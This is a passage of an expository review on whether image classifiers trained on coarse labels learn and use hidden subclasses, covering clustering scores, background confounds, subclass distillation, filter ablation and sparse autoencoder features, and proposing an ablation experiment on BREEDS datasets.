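In the ResNet-50 results, AMI rises overall with depth, even for natural superclasses, so the late clusters are not simply copies of groups already visible in the first layers. But comparing early and late layers only partly shows what training adds, because training shapes the early layers too, and a network's layers transform the image even before training. The fairest comparison would subtract an untrained network's AMI from a trained network's at the same layer, using the same images and number of clusters.

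### Clusters that follow something else

An embedding with a low AMI may still have structure, because its clusters may follow something other than subclass. For example, CLIP's clusters seem to follow posture in photographs of dogs.

The difference between subclasses might also be the next largest in the same embedding. If two clusters divide a set of beagles and poodles into standing and lying dogs, four clusters could separate every combination of breed and posture, so each cluster would contain a single breed. This is another reason to try more clusters than there are subclasses.

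Lowe and colleagues argue that a set of images often has several legitimate groupings, while most datasets have labels for only one. They suggest using datasets with several kinds of label to find out which properties an embedding emphasises. With a dataset of dogs labelled by breed, posture and background, researchers could compare the same clusters with all three sets of labels.

A high AMI can also be misleading, because clusters may match subclasses for the wrong reason, such as similar backgrounds. Lowe and colleagues clustered original and altered photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes. With the supervised ResNet-50, AMI was 69% for the originals and 47% when the object was blacked out, although its outline may have remained visible. When background texture replaced the whole box around the object, AMI fell to 26%, which is well above zero even though the object was gone.

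If the polar bears in a bear superclass form a cluster, the network may have grouped them by the snow in their images. Placing the bears on other backgrounds would test this. If the cluster then broke up, that would suggest the network had learned a typical setting rather than a species.

### Two networks can produce the same clusters

Even clusters that depend on the animals themselves may not affect the network's answer. Suppose the penultimate embedding has two numbers, and the score for "dog" is the first. If beagles lie at (4, 3) and poodles at (4, −3), clustering separates them easily, but both breeds get a "dog" score of 4.

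This doesn't settle whether the network uses breed, because two very different networks could produce the same embedding.

In one network, an earlier layer contains a fur detector, which outputs 4 for every dog, and a markings detector, which outputs 3 for beagles and −3 for poodles. These two outputs become the embedding. Disabling the markings detector does not change the score for "dog".

In the other network, the earlier layer contains a beagle detector, u, and a poodle detector, v. Each outputs 4 for its own breed and 0 for the other. The next layer computes

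(u + v, ¾(u − v)),

which again puts beagles at (4, 3) and poodles at (4, −3). But if we disable the beagle detector, beagles move to (0, 0) and lose their entire score for "dog", while poodles keep theirs.

Clustering the penultimate layer cannot distinguish these networks, because their embeddings are identical. The networks correspond to the two strategies that Nguyen and Kornblith describe, one using shared features and the other using separate features for each subclass. Telling them apart requires changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on its outputs.

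### Subclasses in the output scores

In an ordinary classifier, each superclass has one output score, which leaves little room for subclass information. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2020), in *Subclass Distillation*, trained a classifier with several outputs per superclass. They divided CIFAR-10 into two mixed superclasses. One contained airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the other contained dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Their ResNet-20 had five outputs for each superclass, and the loss for an image was

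L = −log(P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + P₄ + P₅),

where P₁ to P₅ are the probabilities of the five outputs belonging to the correct superclass. This loss depends only on the total, so the network could put everything on one output and ignore the other four.

The researchers matched the ten outputs with the ten original classes in whatever way gave the highest accuracy. Guessing at random among the classes in the correct superclass would give 20% accuracy.

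| Training | Superclass accuracy | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ten labels | 95.6% | 93.5% |
| Two labels, two outputs | 94.3% | – |
| Two labels, ten outputs | 94.2% | 39.3% |
| Two labels, ten outputs, extra loss term | 94.2% | 64.6% |

The 39.3% score shows that some subclass information reached the output even though training did not reward it. The score may understate how well the network separated the classes, because it rarely used many of its outputs. The entropy of output use was 1.87 bits, the same as if the network had used 3.7 outputs equally. A network that used only four outputs could not score above 40%, since each output can match only one class and each class makes up a tenth of the images.

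The extra loss term encourages the network to give different images different patterns of scores, without using subclass labels. It raised the entropy to 3.19 bits, equivalent to about nine equally used outputs. Most of the remaining mistakes were among cats, birds and deer. Because the term is designed to spread images across the outputs, the 64.6% is not evidence of what ordinary training does.

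In this design, the network adds up its subclass outputs to get the probability of each superclass. Accuracy on the ten classes rose by 25 percentage points while superclass accuracy stayed at 94.2%, so separating the subclasses more clearly at the output evidently did not help this network identify the superclasses.

Subclass information can help a second network learn the superclasses, even if it doesn't improve the performance of the network that supplied it. In distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Müller and colleagues used an AlexNet as the student. Its superclass accuracy was 89.1% when it learned from the two labels alone, 90.1% when it also learned from a teacher's two superclass probabilities, and 91.4% when it learned from the ten subclass probabilities. An AlexNet trained on all ten true labels did about as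 well (91.3%).

A more surprising result comes from an experiment with handwritten digits, where the superclasses were 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. The student was trained only on how the teacher divided probability within each group of five outputs, without the superclass labels or the teacher's total probability for each group. It still learned to identify the superclass with an error of 2.06%, compared with 1.57% for a student trained on the labels. The teacher's division of probability within a superclass evidently contained a lot of information about the superclass.

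### When would separating subclasses help?

Another approach is to ask whether separating the subclasses helps a network on a superclass task. In *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks, one on coarse labels and one on finer labels. They tested both on the coarse task, adding up the finer-label network's probabilities within each coarse class.

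Whether finer labels helped depended on how the classes were grouped. When the network could solve the task using shared features such as wheels or paws, as in separating animals from vehicles, training on finer labels never gave an advantage. When the superclasses mixed unrelated subclasses, finer labels could consistently improve accuracy. Müller and colleagues also used mixed superclasses, and training on all ten labels raised superclass accuracy from 94.3% to 95.6%.

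These comparisons support the idea that separate features are more useful for classifying mixed superclasses than natural ones, but they don't show that a network trained only on coarse labels develops such features. Pirovano and colleagues used networks with a single hidden layer of 30 neurons for this comparison, so the result may not hold for a ResNet-50. They cite earlier work in which networks that separated unlabelled subclasses better also tended to perform better on new images, but that correlation could arise without the networks relying on the subclasses.

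### Disabling parts of a network

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, tested what networks use by disabling individual filters. They disabled a filter by setting all its weights to zero, then measured the network's accuracy on new images. One of their networks was an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

A filter in the network's last convolutional layer responded mainly to beds. Disabling it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Disabling a filter that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50%. For more than half the filters in that layer, disabling the filter cut accuracy by over 10% on at least one class.

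"Bed" was not one of the network's labels, so the experiment shows that a network can develop a detector for an unlabelled category and depend on it. But beds are objects found in several labelled scenes, not a subclass of one of them. Detecting beds helps the network distinguish bedrooms from other scenes, whereas a network trained on the label "dog" doesn't need to distinguish beagles from poodles.

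The results also show why an average can hide the effect of an intervention. Suppose disabling a filter lowers accuracy by 23 percentage points for beagles and has no effect on three other breeds. If the breeds are equally common, accuracy on dogs falls by less than 6 points. Overall accuracy across 17 superclasses of the same size falls by only about a third of a point, so a study that reported only that figure would probably miss the change.

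Disabling one filter may also be too weak a test if the network spreads its evidence over several. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the most important filters for a class one after another, accuracy on that class fell by an average of about 28% after five filters and more than 40% after ten. Disabling randomly chosen filters had a negligible effect. The drops may be somewhat exaggerated if the researchers chose the filters and measured the drops on the same photographs, but the contrast with random filters is large.

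### Features from sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so recent studies look for more specific features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding x as a longer list z, most of whose entries are zero or close to it, and then reconstructs x from z:

z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂z + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises large entries in z. Ideally, each entry then stands for one recognisable visual feature. Researchers can set an entry to zero, reconstruct the embedding and let the rest of the network finish its calculation.

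*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied this method to a ConvNeXt classifier that was trained on 70 aircraft families and reached 92.2% accuracy. The autoencoder turned the 768 numbers at each image position into 8,192 features. The image patches that most strongly activated one feature were all from Boeing 737s, mainly on the rear landing gear. For another feature, they were all from 747s, around the wings and engines.

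Sharma also compared suppressing a chosen feature with suppressing a random one, and with passing the embedding through the autoencoder without suppressing anything. Both controls matter because the reconstruction is not exact and could change the predictions by itself. Sharma concludes that some features correspond to recognisable aircraft parts, but that others mix several patterns and that the evidence for a prediction is often spread over several features.

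The 737 and 747 were labelled families, so their features don't show that the classifier learned hidden subclasses. The dataset also labels the variants within each family, which the classifier was not trained to predict. Looking for features specific to one variant, and suppressing them, would test directly whether the classifier learned those subclasses.

In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), researchers trained an autoencoder on a late layer of CLIP and found a feature that responded to blue feathers. When they reduced this feature for a photograph of a blue jay, the predicted species changed to Clark's nutcracker, a mostly grey bird. This shows that a feature can affect the choice between species, but blue feathers might not matter to a classifier that only has to answer "bird."

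Researchers can also easily misjudge what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares those images with reconstructions in which the researchers turned a feature up or down. The images that activate a feature strongly show the setting in which it occurs, and changing the feature helps isolate the visual property it controls. In one case, turning a feature up made only the tail whiter. A feature active mostly on beagles might similarly represent a white-tipped tail rather than the breed.

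### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have taken a network trained only on superclass labels, disabled the features specific to one subclass, and measured superclass accuracy separately for each subclass. There is therefore no direct evidence about whether networks use the subclass clusters that Nguyen and Kornblith or Yang and colleagues found.

The BREEDS datasets would suit such a test. Researchers could train one network on entity-13 and another on its shuffled version, then look for features specific to, say, one kind of bird. They would need to intervene before the penultimate layer, since most directions of the penultimate embedding have no effect on the final classifier's output. They would also need to choose the features on one set of photographs, measure accuracy with those features disabled on another, and compare the result with disabling random features of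 similar strength.

If the shuffled network uses separate features, disabling the bird's features should lower accuracy on the bird more than in the natural network, which could still identify it by its feathers and beak. A small effect would be harder to interpret than a large one, because a network can have several ways to recognise the same thing. If it normally uses a detector for one species but can use feathers instead, disabling the detector might barely change its accuracy.
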